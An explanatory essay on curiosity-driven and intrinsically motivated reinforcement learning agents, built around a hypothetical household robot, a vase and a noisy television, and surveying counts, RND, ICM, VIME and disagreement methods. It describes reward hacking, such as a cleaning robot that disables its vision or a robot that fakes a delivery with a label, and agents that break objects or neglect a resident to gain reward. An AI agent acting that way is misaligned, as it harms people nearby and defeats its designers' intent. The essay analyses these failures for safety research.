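# Side effects and neglect of people in curiosity-driven and intrinsically motivated agents

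## Reinforcement learning, intrinsic reward and the meaning of side effects

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on its surroundings and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Usually the reward represents a task that people have set. Since about 1990, researchers have also built agents with a second kind of reward, which the agent computes from its own experience. The agent may receive this reward, for example, for reaching a place it has rarely visited, making an observation it failed to predict, or keeping many options open. Such agents are called intrinsically motivated, and those that seek novelty or knowledge are called curious agents.

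Intrinsic rewards help agents find solutions they would otherwise miss, but they usually include no term for the people nearby or their belongings. An agent rewarded for surprise gets the same reward for smashing a vase as for opening a cupboard if it predicted both outcomes equally badly.

### A robot in a flat

Consider a household robot in a flat with one resident. Its task is to bring the parcel in its tray to the resident, who is in the bedroom. It has eight actions: stepping in each of four directions, closing its gripper, opening its gripper, pressing a button on the wall, and waiting. Each press of the button makes a television show one of 256 pictures, all equally likely regardless of which pictures came before. A vase stands in the narrow hall. The robot can push past the vase, knocking it over and breaking it, or go round through the kitchen. It can also pick the vase up and drop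 it.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard vocabulary. The state is the situation at one moment: where the robot, the parcel and the resident are, whether the vase is whole, what the screen shows. (Often the agent sees only part of this. A robot in the hall cannot see into the bedroom.) At each step the agent picks an action by a rule called its policy, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. What it tries to maximise is the discounted return, the sum of all rewards to come with later ones counting for less:

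$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, the agent considers only the next reward, and when γ is close to 1, it weighs rewards in the distant future almost as heavily as present ones.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for completing the delivery, however long it takes, and 0 for everything else, and that each step on the way multiplies the value of that reward by a γ of 0.99. The route past the vase takes 15 steps and the route through the kitchen takes 17. Murphy gives 0.99<sup>15</sup> as 0.86 and 0.99<sup>17</sup> as 0.84, so the best policy breaks the vase for a gain of 0.02. More training would not help, because the reward does not depend on whether the vase is broken.

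Before the robot can compare the two routes, it has to find one. Its reward is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere, so early on it has nothing to learn from. If it picks among its eight actions at random, the probability that it produces one particular run of 15 is 1 in 8<sup>15</sup>, or about 1 in 35 trillion. This figure overstates the difficulty, because longer paths also lead to the bedroom, but random movement is still a poor way to search. The simplest common method, ε-greedy exploration, is hardly better. The agent takes the action it currently rates highest, except that with a small probability ε it takes a random one. An alternative is to reward the agent for exploring, with an exploration bonus that is large for actions it has seldom tried in a given state.

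### Adding an intrinsic reward

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the combined reward at each step in the form that most of the field uses:

$$r = e + \beta i$$

Here e is the extrinsic reward for the task, i is the intrinsic reward, and β sets the weight of i relative to e. If the robot gets an intrinsic reward of 1 for each room it enters for the first time, and β is 0.1, then a new room is worth a tenth of a delivery. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a variant in which a single coefficient between 0 and 1 balances the two rewards.

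Engineers typically choose β by hand and leave it fixed. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that β can strongly affect learning, and that the right balance may differ between tasks, stages of training and even states.

The names "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" are slightly misleading, because a robot's own circuits compute both rewards. In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Barto and Şimşek instead define an extrinsic reward function as one that belongs to a particular problem, and an intrinsic one as one that designers write to help with a wide class of problems. They warn that intrinsic rewards "effectively re-define the problem" that the agent is solving. The learning algorithm receives only the sum r, so a point of reward from the television counts exactly as much as a point from the parcel.

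### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Several intrinsic rewards use quantities from information theory, all measurable in bits. Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

The television shows each of 256 pictures with probability 1/256, so its entropy is 8 bits. If it always showed the same picture, its entropy would be 0.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

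$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If the robot gives even odds that the resident is in the bedroom or the kitchen, then hears a cough and moves to 90% for the bedroom, the divergence of its new belief from its old one is 0.9 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. Swapping the two beliefs gives 0.74 bits. Hou and colleagues define information gain as this divergence of new beliefs from old after the agent sees some data, where the beliefs are about how the world works.

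Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Between an action A and the state S′ that follows, it is a difference of two entropies:

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S'\mid A)$$

The second term is the unpredictability that remains once the action is known. Suppose a lamp's switch works nine times in ten and otherwise does the opposite, and a robot chooses "on" and "off" equally often. The lamp's entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.47 remain when the choice is known, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. This matches the cough example because mutual information is the average KL divergence between beliefs about the outcome after and before learning the action. *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) defines empowerment, a measure of an agent's control over its future, using the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions can give.

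None of the three formulas distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and would shrink with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the world that no amount of data removes. When the robot first meets the button, its uncertainty about what the button does is epistemic. Once it knows that each press brings one of 256 equally likely pictures, it has nothing more to learn, and the remaining 8 bits of uncertainty about the next picture are aleatoric. A curious agent that mistakes aleatoric uncertainty for epistemic uncertainty may keep pressing the button, which is the noisy-TV problem.

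Hou and colleagues call separating the two "extremely challenging", and the television example suggests why. After 256 presses, the robot will on average still have 94 pictures it has never seen, so for a long time pure noise looks much like a rich subject that the robot has only begun to study. The robot also triggers this noise itself, unlike the noise from a television that somebody left on, so it can keep producing more.

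### Where the idea came from

The term "intrinsic motivation" comes from psychology, and Barto (2012) recounts the history of the idea in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*. In the 1940s the dominant theory, Clark Hull's, traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger and pain, or to signals that an animal had learned to associate with them. Hull's theory did not explain why hungry rats would sometimes explore a new space rather than eat, or why rats would cross an electrified grid to reach one. Harry Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without any reward. Robert White argued in 1959 that such behaviour builds competence, a general ability to deal with one's environment. Daniel Berlyne looked for its triggers in novelty, surprise and complexity, and thought moderate novelty the most attractive and too much unpleasant.

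*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) defines curiosity as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment" and turns it into an algorithm. Schmidhuber's first version, published under the heading of curiosity and boredom, rewarded the agent whenever its predictions failed. As the predictions improved, the reward shrank, and the agent got "bored" and moved on. He saw that this fails where the world is random, because the predictions there never improve, so the reward never shrinks. The 1991 system therefore added a second module that estimated how reliable the predictions were, and it rewarded changes in that reliability, on top of any external reward. In an artificial, partly random world of 100 states, the system's prediction error fell up to ten times faster than under random search.

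Andrew Barto, Satinder Singh and their colleagues took up White's idea of competence in the 2000s. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Barto and Chentanez put an agent in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. The agent received an intrinsic reward for unexpected changes in light or sound, and this reward faded as the agent learned to produce and predict the changes. It learned to control the light first, then moved on to harder effects. The hardest was making the monkey cry out, which took 14 actions in the right order. When the cry also earned an extrinsic reward, the agent with intrinsic reward learned to produce it far sooner than an agent without.

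That comparison doesn't show whether the intrinsic reward or the growing stock of reusable skills helped, since the successful agent had both. Barto and Şimşek tested the two separately in a simplified playroom. The skills clearly improved performance, but adding the original intrinsic reward helped very little, and performance fell as its weight rose. A second design, which rewarded improvement in the skills, helped early on but later became a distraction. Barto and Şimşek argue that one task is the wrong test because intrinsic reward should help over many later tasks. They may well be right, but this means accepting that performance on the current task can suffer. These experiments measured rewards, steps and prediction errors. The playroom had no people in it and nothing that could break, so the experiments could not detect harm to anything else.

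### Side effects and neglect

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. More exactly, a side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require and that people would mind. Damaging the vase is a side effect in this sense. Moving the parcel is not, because the task requires it, and neither is stirring up a little dust, because nobody minds.

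Household robots have already caused side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept going, smearing them around the house, and another in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and caught it. Both machines were doing their job, perhaps even optimally, given the information they had. Saisubramanian and colleagues also sort side effects by several properties, of which reversibility matters most for exploring agents. A robot can paint over a mark it leaves on a wall, but no amount of skill will let it undo breaking a vase.

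An agent neglects a person when its objective gives that person's interests no weight, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The nearest established idea is the "indifference" that Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no value to the others, so the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage on the task. The difference of two hundredths in reward between the hall and the kitchen is such an advantage. The resident matters to the robot's reward only as the place where the parcel has to go. A robot that barges in at three in the morning scores as well as one that waits until breakfast, or slightly better because of discounting.

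Neglect and side effects can occur separately. If the kitchen route were shorter, the robot could neglect the resident for years without ever touching the vase. A robot with a heavy penalty for breakages may still knock over a glass vase that its camera fails to detect. Saisubramanian and colleagues give a related example of driverless cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls that would not leave the road. People wanted the rule against hitting obstacles, but the cars did not know that edging forward would startle the birds. Better knowledge fixes this kind of failure, but it does not help when a robot's objective gives the resident no weight, because that robot could predict the breakage perfectly and still go ahead.

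Failing to deliver the parcel is task failure, whether or not the vase survives. In reward hacking, the agent gets a high score without doing what the designer meant. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and switches off its own vision. In the flat, a robot might hold the parcel's label up to a sensor by the bedroom door and keep the parcel. The reward would then measure the delivery incorrectly, whereas in the vase example it measures the delivery correctly but leaves out everything else.

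Malice means aiming at the harm, which is why Saisubramanian and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks on a system from their subject. A robot rewarded only for its delivery gains nothing from breaking a vase on the way, but a robot rewarded for surprise may gain something from the crash itself. The damage is then more than a by-product of the route, but it is still not malicious, because the reward would be just as large if the vase were worthless and nobody cared about it.

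### Damage during learning and damage afterwards

An agent can do harm because its objective is wrong or because it has not finished learning. Amodei and colleagues distinguish these causes by asking what the agent would do with perfect learning and unlimited data. The robot that pushes past the vase to save two steps would still do so. Their example of harm from trying things out is a cleaning robot that experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

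A correct objective does not prevent such harm. Suppose the robot's reward includes a severe penalty for breaking a vase, and the robot has to carry the vase for 50 steps while it explores by the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1. At each step, it has a 0.1/8, or 1.25%, chance of opening its gripper at random. Over 50 steps, the chance of dropping the vase is 47%. The robot learns from the penalty only after it has broken the vase. Amodei and colleagues warn that exploring with a coherent plan could do more damage than making scattered random moves.

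An intrinsic reward blurs the boundary between the two kinds of harm, because exploring is part of what the agent optimises. If the reward fades as the flat becomes familiar, the exploring stops and any damage from it belongs to the learning period. If the reward never fades, as may happen with the television, the finished policy keeps exploring. Barto and Şimşek suggest making intrinsic rewards transient, or splitting an agent's life into a developmental phase with only intrinsic rewards and a mature phase with only extrinsic ones, although they consider a strict split neither realistic nor necessary. They wanted to protect the task, but for the resident much depends on where the developmental phase takes place. Exploring in a simulator would not break the vase, and Amodei and colleagues recommend it as one way to reduce the danger, but they expect that some real-world exploration will probably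 always be necessary.

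## Novelty and surprise as rewards

An exploration bonus has to be high for things that are new to the agent and fall as they become familiar. Designers have based such bonuses on novelty, which is how rarely the agent has encountered a state, and on surprise, which is how badly it predicted what it then observed. The two usually go together, since the robot cannot predict the contents of a room it has never entered, but they differ when the robot is in front of the television.

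### Counting visits

In a small world, the agent can keep a table of how many times it has visited each state. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give two common bonuses, 1/n and 1/√n, where n is the number of visits. Under 1/√n, the bonus for a state is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Each visit adds 1 to n, so the bonus keeps shrinking.

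The bonus uses a square root because, when an agent tries an action n times and averages the results, its error shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The bonus therefore tracks how wrong the agent may still be. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that adds β/√n to the estimated reward and limits how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. The paper also cites a proof that a bonus that stays below a multiple of 1/n cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent explores too little.

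A table of visits can also reward damage. "Robot by the sink, vase whole" and "robot by the sink, vase broken" are different states, so they have separate entries in the table. If the robot can stand in 100 places, breaking the vase lets it reach 100 states with a count of zero, and it can collect the full bonus again in places where the bonus had run out. Moving a chair would have the same effect.

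Counting works nearly optimally when the number of states is finite, as *RLeXplore* (2024) notes, but it scales badly. A robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would be zero. Bellemare and colleagues' answer is the pseudo-count. Their agent trains a density model, which assigns a probability to each image according to what the agent has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after one such update. If the model were counting, the update would add one sighting to the image's count N and one to the total n:

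$$\rho = \frac{N}{n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{N+1}{n+1}$$

Solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

$$N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

Suppose one look at the broken vase raises the model's probability for it from 0.02 to 0.03. The pseudo-count is then 1.94, as if the robot had seen the vase about twice. If the probability had risen to 0.0201 instead, the pseudo-count would be 196 and the bonus a tenth as large. The bonus fades because each further sighting changes the model less. Seeing one image also raises the probability of similar ones, so a new angle on a familiar kitchen starts with a high count.

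Bellemare and colleagues tried this on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game of trap-filled rooms in which rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart. With a bonus of about 0.05/√N, their agent learned to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

### Predicting the next observation

A surprise-seeking agent has a forward model that predicts the next observation from the current observation and the agent's action. The intrinsic reward is the size of the prediction error. This quickly goes wrong when the observations are raw pixels. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves in a breeze. No practical model can predict where each leaf will be, so an agent that watches a tree keeps collecting reward, although the leaves make no difference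 to anything it does.

Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM, therefore predicts a shorter description of the image. An encoder turns each observation s into a list of numbers, its features φ(s). An inverse model receives the features from before and after a step and has to work out which action the agent took. The encoder trains along with it, so it learns to keep whatever helps to identify the action, and the leaves do not help. The forward model then predicts the next features, written φ̂, and its error gives the reward:

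$$i = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\|\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\|^2$$

The factor η scales the reward. Suppose η is 1 and one feature runs from 0 for a shut cupboard to 1 for an open one. The robot pulls the handle, the forward model predicts 0.2, and the door opens fully. The reward is half of 0.8 squared, or 0.32. The reward shrinks as the forward model learns, so if training moves the next prediction to 0.6, the reward for the second pull is 0.08.

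Pathak and colleagues wanted features that cover both what the agent controls and what it cannot control but can be affected by, such as a car with another driver. The inverse model is better suited to the first kind, because an oncoming car may reveal nothing about the agent's last action. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) concede in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that these features may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. Pathak and colleagues also list other agents among the distractions when their movements are hard to predict and "irrelevant to the agent's goals". A resident asleep in the next room fits that description, so the module would filter out the resident along with the leaves.

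### The noisy-TV problem

Burda and colleagues' large-scale study defines surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what then happened:

$$i = -\log_2 p(\text{what happened})$$

If the robot gives even odds that the cupboard will open, it receives a reward of 1 bit when the cupboard opens. Once the robot is 99% sure, the reward for the same event falls to 0.014 bits. But however long the robot trains, the best probability it can give to the television's next picture is 1/256, so every button press still gives a reward of 8 bits, the television's full entropy. More generally, an agent with a perfect model still receives an average reward equal to the entropy of whatever happens next, so it seeks out the most random events it can find. With a γ of 0.99, pressing the button for ever has a discounted value of 8/(1 − 0.99), or 800 bits. Whether that outweighs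 the reward for the parcel depends on β.

Measuring surprise as squared error does not help, because the best prediction for a random picture is the average of all 256, a grey blur, and the error that remains is the variance of the pictures. Burda and colleagues point out that the same thing happens without true randomness when the learning algorithm is too weak or the agent cannot see what it would need to see. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes an ICM agent that was supposed to search a simulated maze for a valuable item but kept tagging the walls with a laser-like gadget instead. The marks were predictable in theory but too hard for the agent's model to predict in practice. The pattern in which glass shatters is probably too hard as well. A vase breaks only once, which limits the reward, but an agent could get the reward many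 times from a shelf of glasses.

A novelty-seeking agent does better in front of this television. After 25,600 presses it has seen each picture about 100 times, and a 1/√n bonus has fallen to about 0.1. Savinov and Lillicrap built an agent on a similar principle. It stores observations in memory and receives a reward only for those that would take many steps to reach from anything already stored. Once every channel is in memory, changing channels earns no reward, even though the order is still unpredictable. This depends on there being few channels. Static hardly ever repeats, so every screen of it is new to an agent that counts exact images.

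### Noise in the background and noise at the press of a button

ICM filters out background noise, such as leaves that move whatever the agent does, but not noise that the agent triggers. The television changes when the robot presses the button, so the inverse model can use a new picture as good evidence of the press. Because the encoder handles one image at a time, it can register the change only if its features distinguish the pictures. The forward model is then trained to predict those features but cannot.

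The large-scale study tested this in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. Agents never found the goal without curiosity, but typically learned to reach it every time when given a bonus for prediction error. The researchers had not noticed any noisy-TV effect in their video game experiments, so they put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically with both ICM's features and random ones, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently in long enough runs.

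Later accounts tend to leave out that the agents in the maze also had a goal to reach, and that some of them eventually pursued it instead of watching the screen. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which proposes rewarding progress in prediction instead of prediction error, describes the agent in this line of work as one that will stare at the screen for ever. The formula predicts this behaviour for an agent with no other reward.

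### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues' other 2018 method, random network distillation or RND, avoids predicting the future at all. It uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of meaningless numbers f(x). The predictor network trains to output the same numbers for the observations that the agent meets. The bonus is the predictor's squared error:

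$$i = \|\hat{f}(x) - f(x)\|^2$$

Suppose the target outputs 3 for a view of the hall and the predictor outputs 1. The bonus is 4. If one round of training moves the predictor to 1.5, the bonus for the same view falls to 2.25, and after many visits it is close to zero. The predictor has not been trained on a view of the broken vase, so its error there is likely to be larger.

The predictor might learn to copy the target everywhere, including on things the agent has never seen. Burda and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, added varying numbers of examples of another digit, and measured its error on fresh examples of that digit. The error fell as the number of examples rose, as a measure of novelty should. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) still lists two serious drawbacks of RND: the bonus disappears as the predictor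 generalises, and the method depends on how the random network is set up.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four reasons why a prediction can be wrong: the predictor has had too little data, the right answer is itself random, the predictor lacks the information or capacity to give it, or training fails to find the best predictor the network could represent. Only the lack of data indicates novelty. RND doesn't prevent training failures, but it removes the other two causes. Its target always gives the same output for the same image, so the right answer isn't random. The predictor sees that same image, and designers can give it the same structure as the target, so it has the information and capacity it needs.

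They compared this bonus with a bonus for forward-prediction error on six Atari games, changing only what the predictor had to predict. The underlying learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a standard method that they also ran without any bonus. On *Montezuma's Revenge* the average final scores were:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| PPO with RND | 8,152 |
| Average human player | 4,753 |
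| PPO alone | 2,497 |
| PPO with forward-prediction error | 400 |

The agent with the forward-prediction bonus did worse than the agent with no bonus because it ran into a version of the noisy-television problem. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, the researchers had made the controls "sticky", so that the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This unintentionally made the boundary between two rooms a source of noise. The agent could not predict whether its next step would take it across, so it ended up going back and forth. The bonus is not always this harmful. On *Venture*, another of the six games, the same kind of agent scored 1,712, close to RND's 1,859, while plain PPO scored 0.

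### Later tests with random noise

In OpenAI's post *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, RND's developers called it "immune to the noisy-TV problem". This is roughly right for a television with 256 pictures, since the predictor can learn the target's output for all of them. With static, the target's output for each image is fixed, but the images keep changing, so the predictor is always short of data, which is what RND rewards.

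Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds with four or six rooms (*How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, 2022). One otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. The noise trapped both RND agents and agents rewarded for forward-prediction error. The researchers' own agent, which also predicted how noisy each outcome would be and subtracted this from its error, kept exploring. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) reports a similar result in a 3D maze where the agent could watch television at any time. RND's highest intrinsic rewards came from the television, and only a version with an added memory module outperformed an agent with no intrinsic reward.

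*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a four-room maze with noise that they could visit but not trigger. An extra coordinate in the agent's observations took a new random value at every step in one room and stayed at zero elsewhere. The test compared PPO plus RND with a goal-conditioned learner, which receives a description of the state to reach and no reward. That learner heads for states that are similar to the goal according to its features, and training lowers this similarity for places it has searched without finding the goal.

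The RND agent spent two to four times as long in the noisy room, even after it had found the goal. The noise had a much smaller effect on task success. RND's success rate fell by about 11% from 90% without noise, and the other learner's fell by about 8% from 98%. An engineer who looked only at success rates could easily have missed the agent's attraction to the noisy room.

Another experiment by the same researchers involved no noise. They added a third dimension to the maze, along which the agent could move freely, although the start and the goal both lay at zero. RND covered about 65% of the enlarged space and the goal-conditioned learner about 40%. This kind of exploration may matter more to the resident than the television does. On its way to the bedroom, a robot can open drawers, move ornaments and flip light switches, and a novelty bonus rewards it for trying the combinations whether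 or not they have anything to do with the parcel.

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, take a different approach to noise. Their agent learns features that match its present state and action to later states in the same run. It receives more reward where the match is poor, which means the later states were hard to predict. Colours that change at random at every step don't help predict later states, so encoding them would not improve the match. In a 256 by 256 grid with a noisy region, the agent visited every cell. The researchers did not run RND on that grid, but in other environments without a task reward, their agent visited more states than RND or ICM did.

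This success may not carry over to the robot's television. If a picture stays on the screen until the next press, it predicts what the screen will show a moment later, which makes it useful information for the features to encode. Mohamed and colleagues also count it as an advantage that their reward does not tend towards zero as the agent covers its world, as RND's and ICM's rewards do. In one of their mazes, a simulated humanoid learned to jump over the wall, which no other method they tried had discovered. This is an impressive result in a simulator, but a home robot whose bonus never runs out would go on looking for such surprises after it had learned its job.

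### Dancing with skulls

Once the RND agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it often kept playing with deadly objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and getting on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in another game, *Pitfall!* They suggest that dangerous states may be rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to achieve. The predictor would then have had little practice on them, so the bonus would stay high. They did not test this explanation, but a recording of the bonus over one game fits it. Many of the spikes came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, and some when it lost a life.

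The design also reduced the penalty for dying. Normally the end of a game cuts off all future reward, which teaches an agent to stay alive. Burda and colleagues let the intrinsic reward continue into the next game, arguing that an agent might otherwise avoid risky moves that lead to new places. An agent that dies then loses only the time needed to replay the opening. Agents that received no game reward explored more rooms under this rule.

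In their large-scale study, the same rule had a nearly opposite effect. The agents received no game reward and no signal that a game had ended, so death was just another transition. They still learned to avoid it, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict and which therefore earned them very little reward. In *Breakout*, where the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern, and running out of lives restores the original one. An agent that sought unpredictable patterns therefore had to keep the ball in play. When two curiosity-driven agents played *Pong* against each other, their rallies went on for so long that the game software broke down.

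These findings are compatible. The bonus depends on how unfamiliar a state is, so it is large for a rare near-miss and small for a death that leads back to a familiar screen. The agent was cautious in *Breakout* because dying reset the game, but a flat doesn't reset after an accident. If the robot broke the vase, there would be shards on the floor and a resident sweeping them up. If the resident had a serious accident, paramedics would arrive with equipment the robot had never seen. An agent that seeks novelty or surprise would get more reward from either event than from an uneventful afternoon.

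## Information gain as a reward

A reward for surprise pays for bad predictions whether or not the agent learns from them. An agent can instead receive its reward for the learning itself. Suppose it keeps a probability for each hypothesis θ about how the world works, so that its information gain is the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old. Before taking an action a, the agent does not know which observation o will follow, so it averages over the possible observations. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, build their reward on this average, the expected information gain:

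$$\text{EIG}(a) = \sum_o p(o\mid a)\; D\big(p(\theta\mid a,o)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

This is the mutual information between the observation and the hypothesis, so it is also a difference of two entropies:

$$\text{EIG}(a) = H(o\mid a) - H(o\mid a,\theta)$$

Here H(o|a) is how unpredictable the outcome is to the agent now, and H(o|a,θ) is how unpredictable it would be, on average, if the agent knew the true hypothesis. The formula subtracts the aleatoric part from the average surprise.

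### A coin, the television and the vase

Suppose the robot finds a coin that may be bent, and at first considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. It gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the outcome of the first flip has an entropy of 1 bit. If the robot knew the bias, the entropy would still be 0.72 bits on average, so the first flip yields about 0.28 bits of information about the bias. The second flip yields 0.20 bits on average, the third 0.15 and the hundredth 0.007. If the coin turns out to be fair, an agent rewarded for surprise still gets about 1 bit for the hundredth flip and for every flip after it.

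The television is like a die with 256 faces. If the robot starts out considering every set of 256 probabilities equally plausible, the first press yields 0.61 bits of information. After 256 presses the next one yields about 0.32 bits, and after 25,600 it yields about 0.007. The robot may therefore watch for quite a while, but its reward shrinks as it does.

Now suppose the robot holds the vase over a tiled floor and gives even odds to the hypotheses that a dropped vase always breaks and that it never does. Dropping the vase raises the probability of the correct hypothesis from 0.5 to 1, a gain of log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.5), or 1 bit. Dropping a second vase gains no information. So this agent eventually leaves the television, but it has a reason to break one of every kind of object. If its beliefs about plates, lamps and wine glasses are independent, each offers another bit, and a flat with 40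 kinds of breakable object offers 40 bits.

Solving the noisy-TV problem does not prevent side effects, because the robot can learn what happens when the vase falls and how the resident reacts. If the robot assigns a 50% probability to a dropped saucepan waking the resident at night, and the outcome is always the same, it also gains 1 bit of information by finding out.

Prior knowledge weakens the incentive to break things. A robot that is already 99% sure that vases break when dropped expects to gain only 0.08 bits of information by dropping one, so training on videos of other people's accidents might prevent some breakages. The videos would still leave some questions open, such as how far the pieces travel. Planning ahead may also help a little. A far-sighted agent might try the harmless experiments first, since it can learn things from a whole vase that it can't learn from a broken one.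 But information gain includes no penalty for breaking the vase, so any penalty would have to come from another part of the agent's objective.

### Measuring how far beliefs move

Exact updating works for two hypotheses about a vase, but in a neural network that predicts camera images, every combination of weights is a separate hypothesis, and nobody can compute the new probabilities exactly. Houthooft and colleagues' Variational Information Maximizing Exploration (VIME) approximates them. For each weight, the network stores a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value, and these represent the agent's beliefs. After each step, the agent calculates how updating on the new observation would change these beliefs. The bonus is the KL divergence of the changed beliefs from the old ones, multiplied by a scaling factor.

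If the mean of one weight moves by one standard deviation and its spread stays the same, that weight contributes 0.72 bits to the reward. A move of a tenth of a standard deviation contributes a hundredth of that. Swapping the old and new beliefs in the divergence would give a slightly different reward, which corresponds to how much more compactly the agent can describe its experience. Houthooft and colleagues noticed no significant difference between the two rewards in their experiments, because they are nearly equal when the changes in belief are small.

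VIME also divides each information gain by the median of recent gains. Houthooft and colleagues argue that this does no harm once the model is complete, because every step then gets about the same reward. Before that point, though, a small discovery late in training can bring as much reward as a large one did early on. If an agent has explored everything in a flat except the glass shelf, the shelf could be as attractive to it as the whole flat once was.

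Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks with very sparse rewards. In one, a car received a reward only when it got out of a valley, and in another, a cheetah received one only after running more than five units forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal, while agents with VIME performed significantly better.

### Disagreement and estimated noise

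Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, avoid keeping a probability distribution over weights. They train five forward models, which start from different random weights and learn from different random samples of the agent's experience. The reward is the variance of the five predictions around their mean f̄:

$$i = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\|f_j(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\|^2$$

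Suppose one feature is 0 for a whole vase and 1 for a broken one. Five models with no experience of falling vases might predict 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The mean is 0.6, and the reward for dropping the vase is the variance, 0.24. Once the models have learned what happens, they all predict 1 and the reward is 0. In front of the television, they all come to predict the same grey average, so the reward also disappears, even though every prediction is still wrong.

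The formula does not depend on what happens next, so the agent can calculate its reward for dropping the vase before it lets go. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta used this property to train the policy directly by gradient descent, without reinforcement learning. With this method, a real robot arm learned to interact with objects from scratch. An engineer might use the same property to check which objects in a flat attract the robot before switching on its motors.

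The five models' predictions of noise converge only after the models have been trained on enough of it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the disagreement method handled the noise in their small grid worlds well. It did badly in the video game *Mario* when one action brought up a random photograph, and considerably worse when that action produced random pixels instead. The researchers suspect that the method fails when the noise includes many new images.

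In their own noise-subtracting agents, which they call aleatoric mapping agents, one network predicts both the next observation, ŝ, and the variance σ̂² of each of its parts:

$$i = \|s' - \hat{s}\|^2 - \lambda \sum_k \hat{\sigma}_k^2$$

Suppose λ is 1 and the television's pictures differ from the predicted grey by an average squared error of 40. Once the network has learned to predict a total variance of 40, the average reward is zero. A network could offset all its errors by predicting high variance, so training penalizes such predictions. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues made the penalty ten times as strong, the agent's greatest distance in *Mario* rose from 616 to 1,092 without added noise, but fell from 715 to 451 with it. They also warn that variance estimates may be unreliable for unfamiliar data, which a curious agent seeks out.

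The Atari game *Bank Heist* turned out to contain an unintentional noisy television. The player robs banks in a maze while police cars give chase, and leaving the maze moves the banks to random places. An ICM agent with no game reward kept going in and out of the maze and dropping dynamite that exploded at unpredictable moments. An aleatoric mapping agent learned that the police left it alone if it robbed no banks, which gave it plenty of time to explore. It explored well in four runs out of five and gave up in the other. The subtraction removed the attraction to noise, but the agent was still not playing the game.

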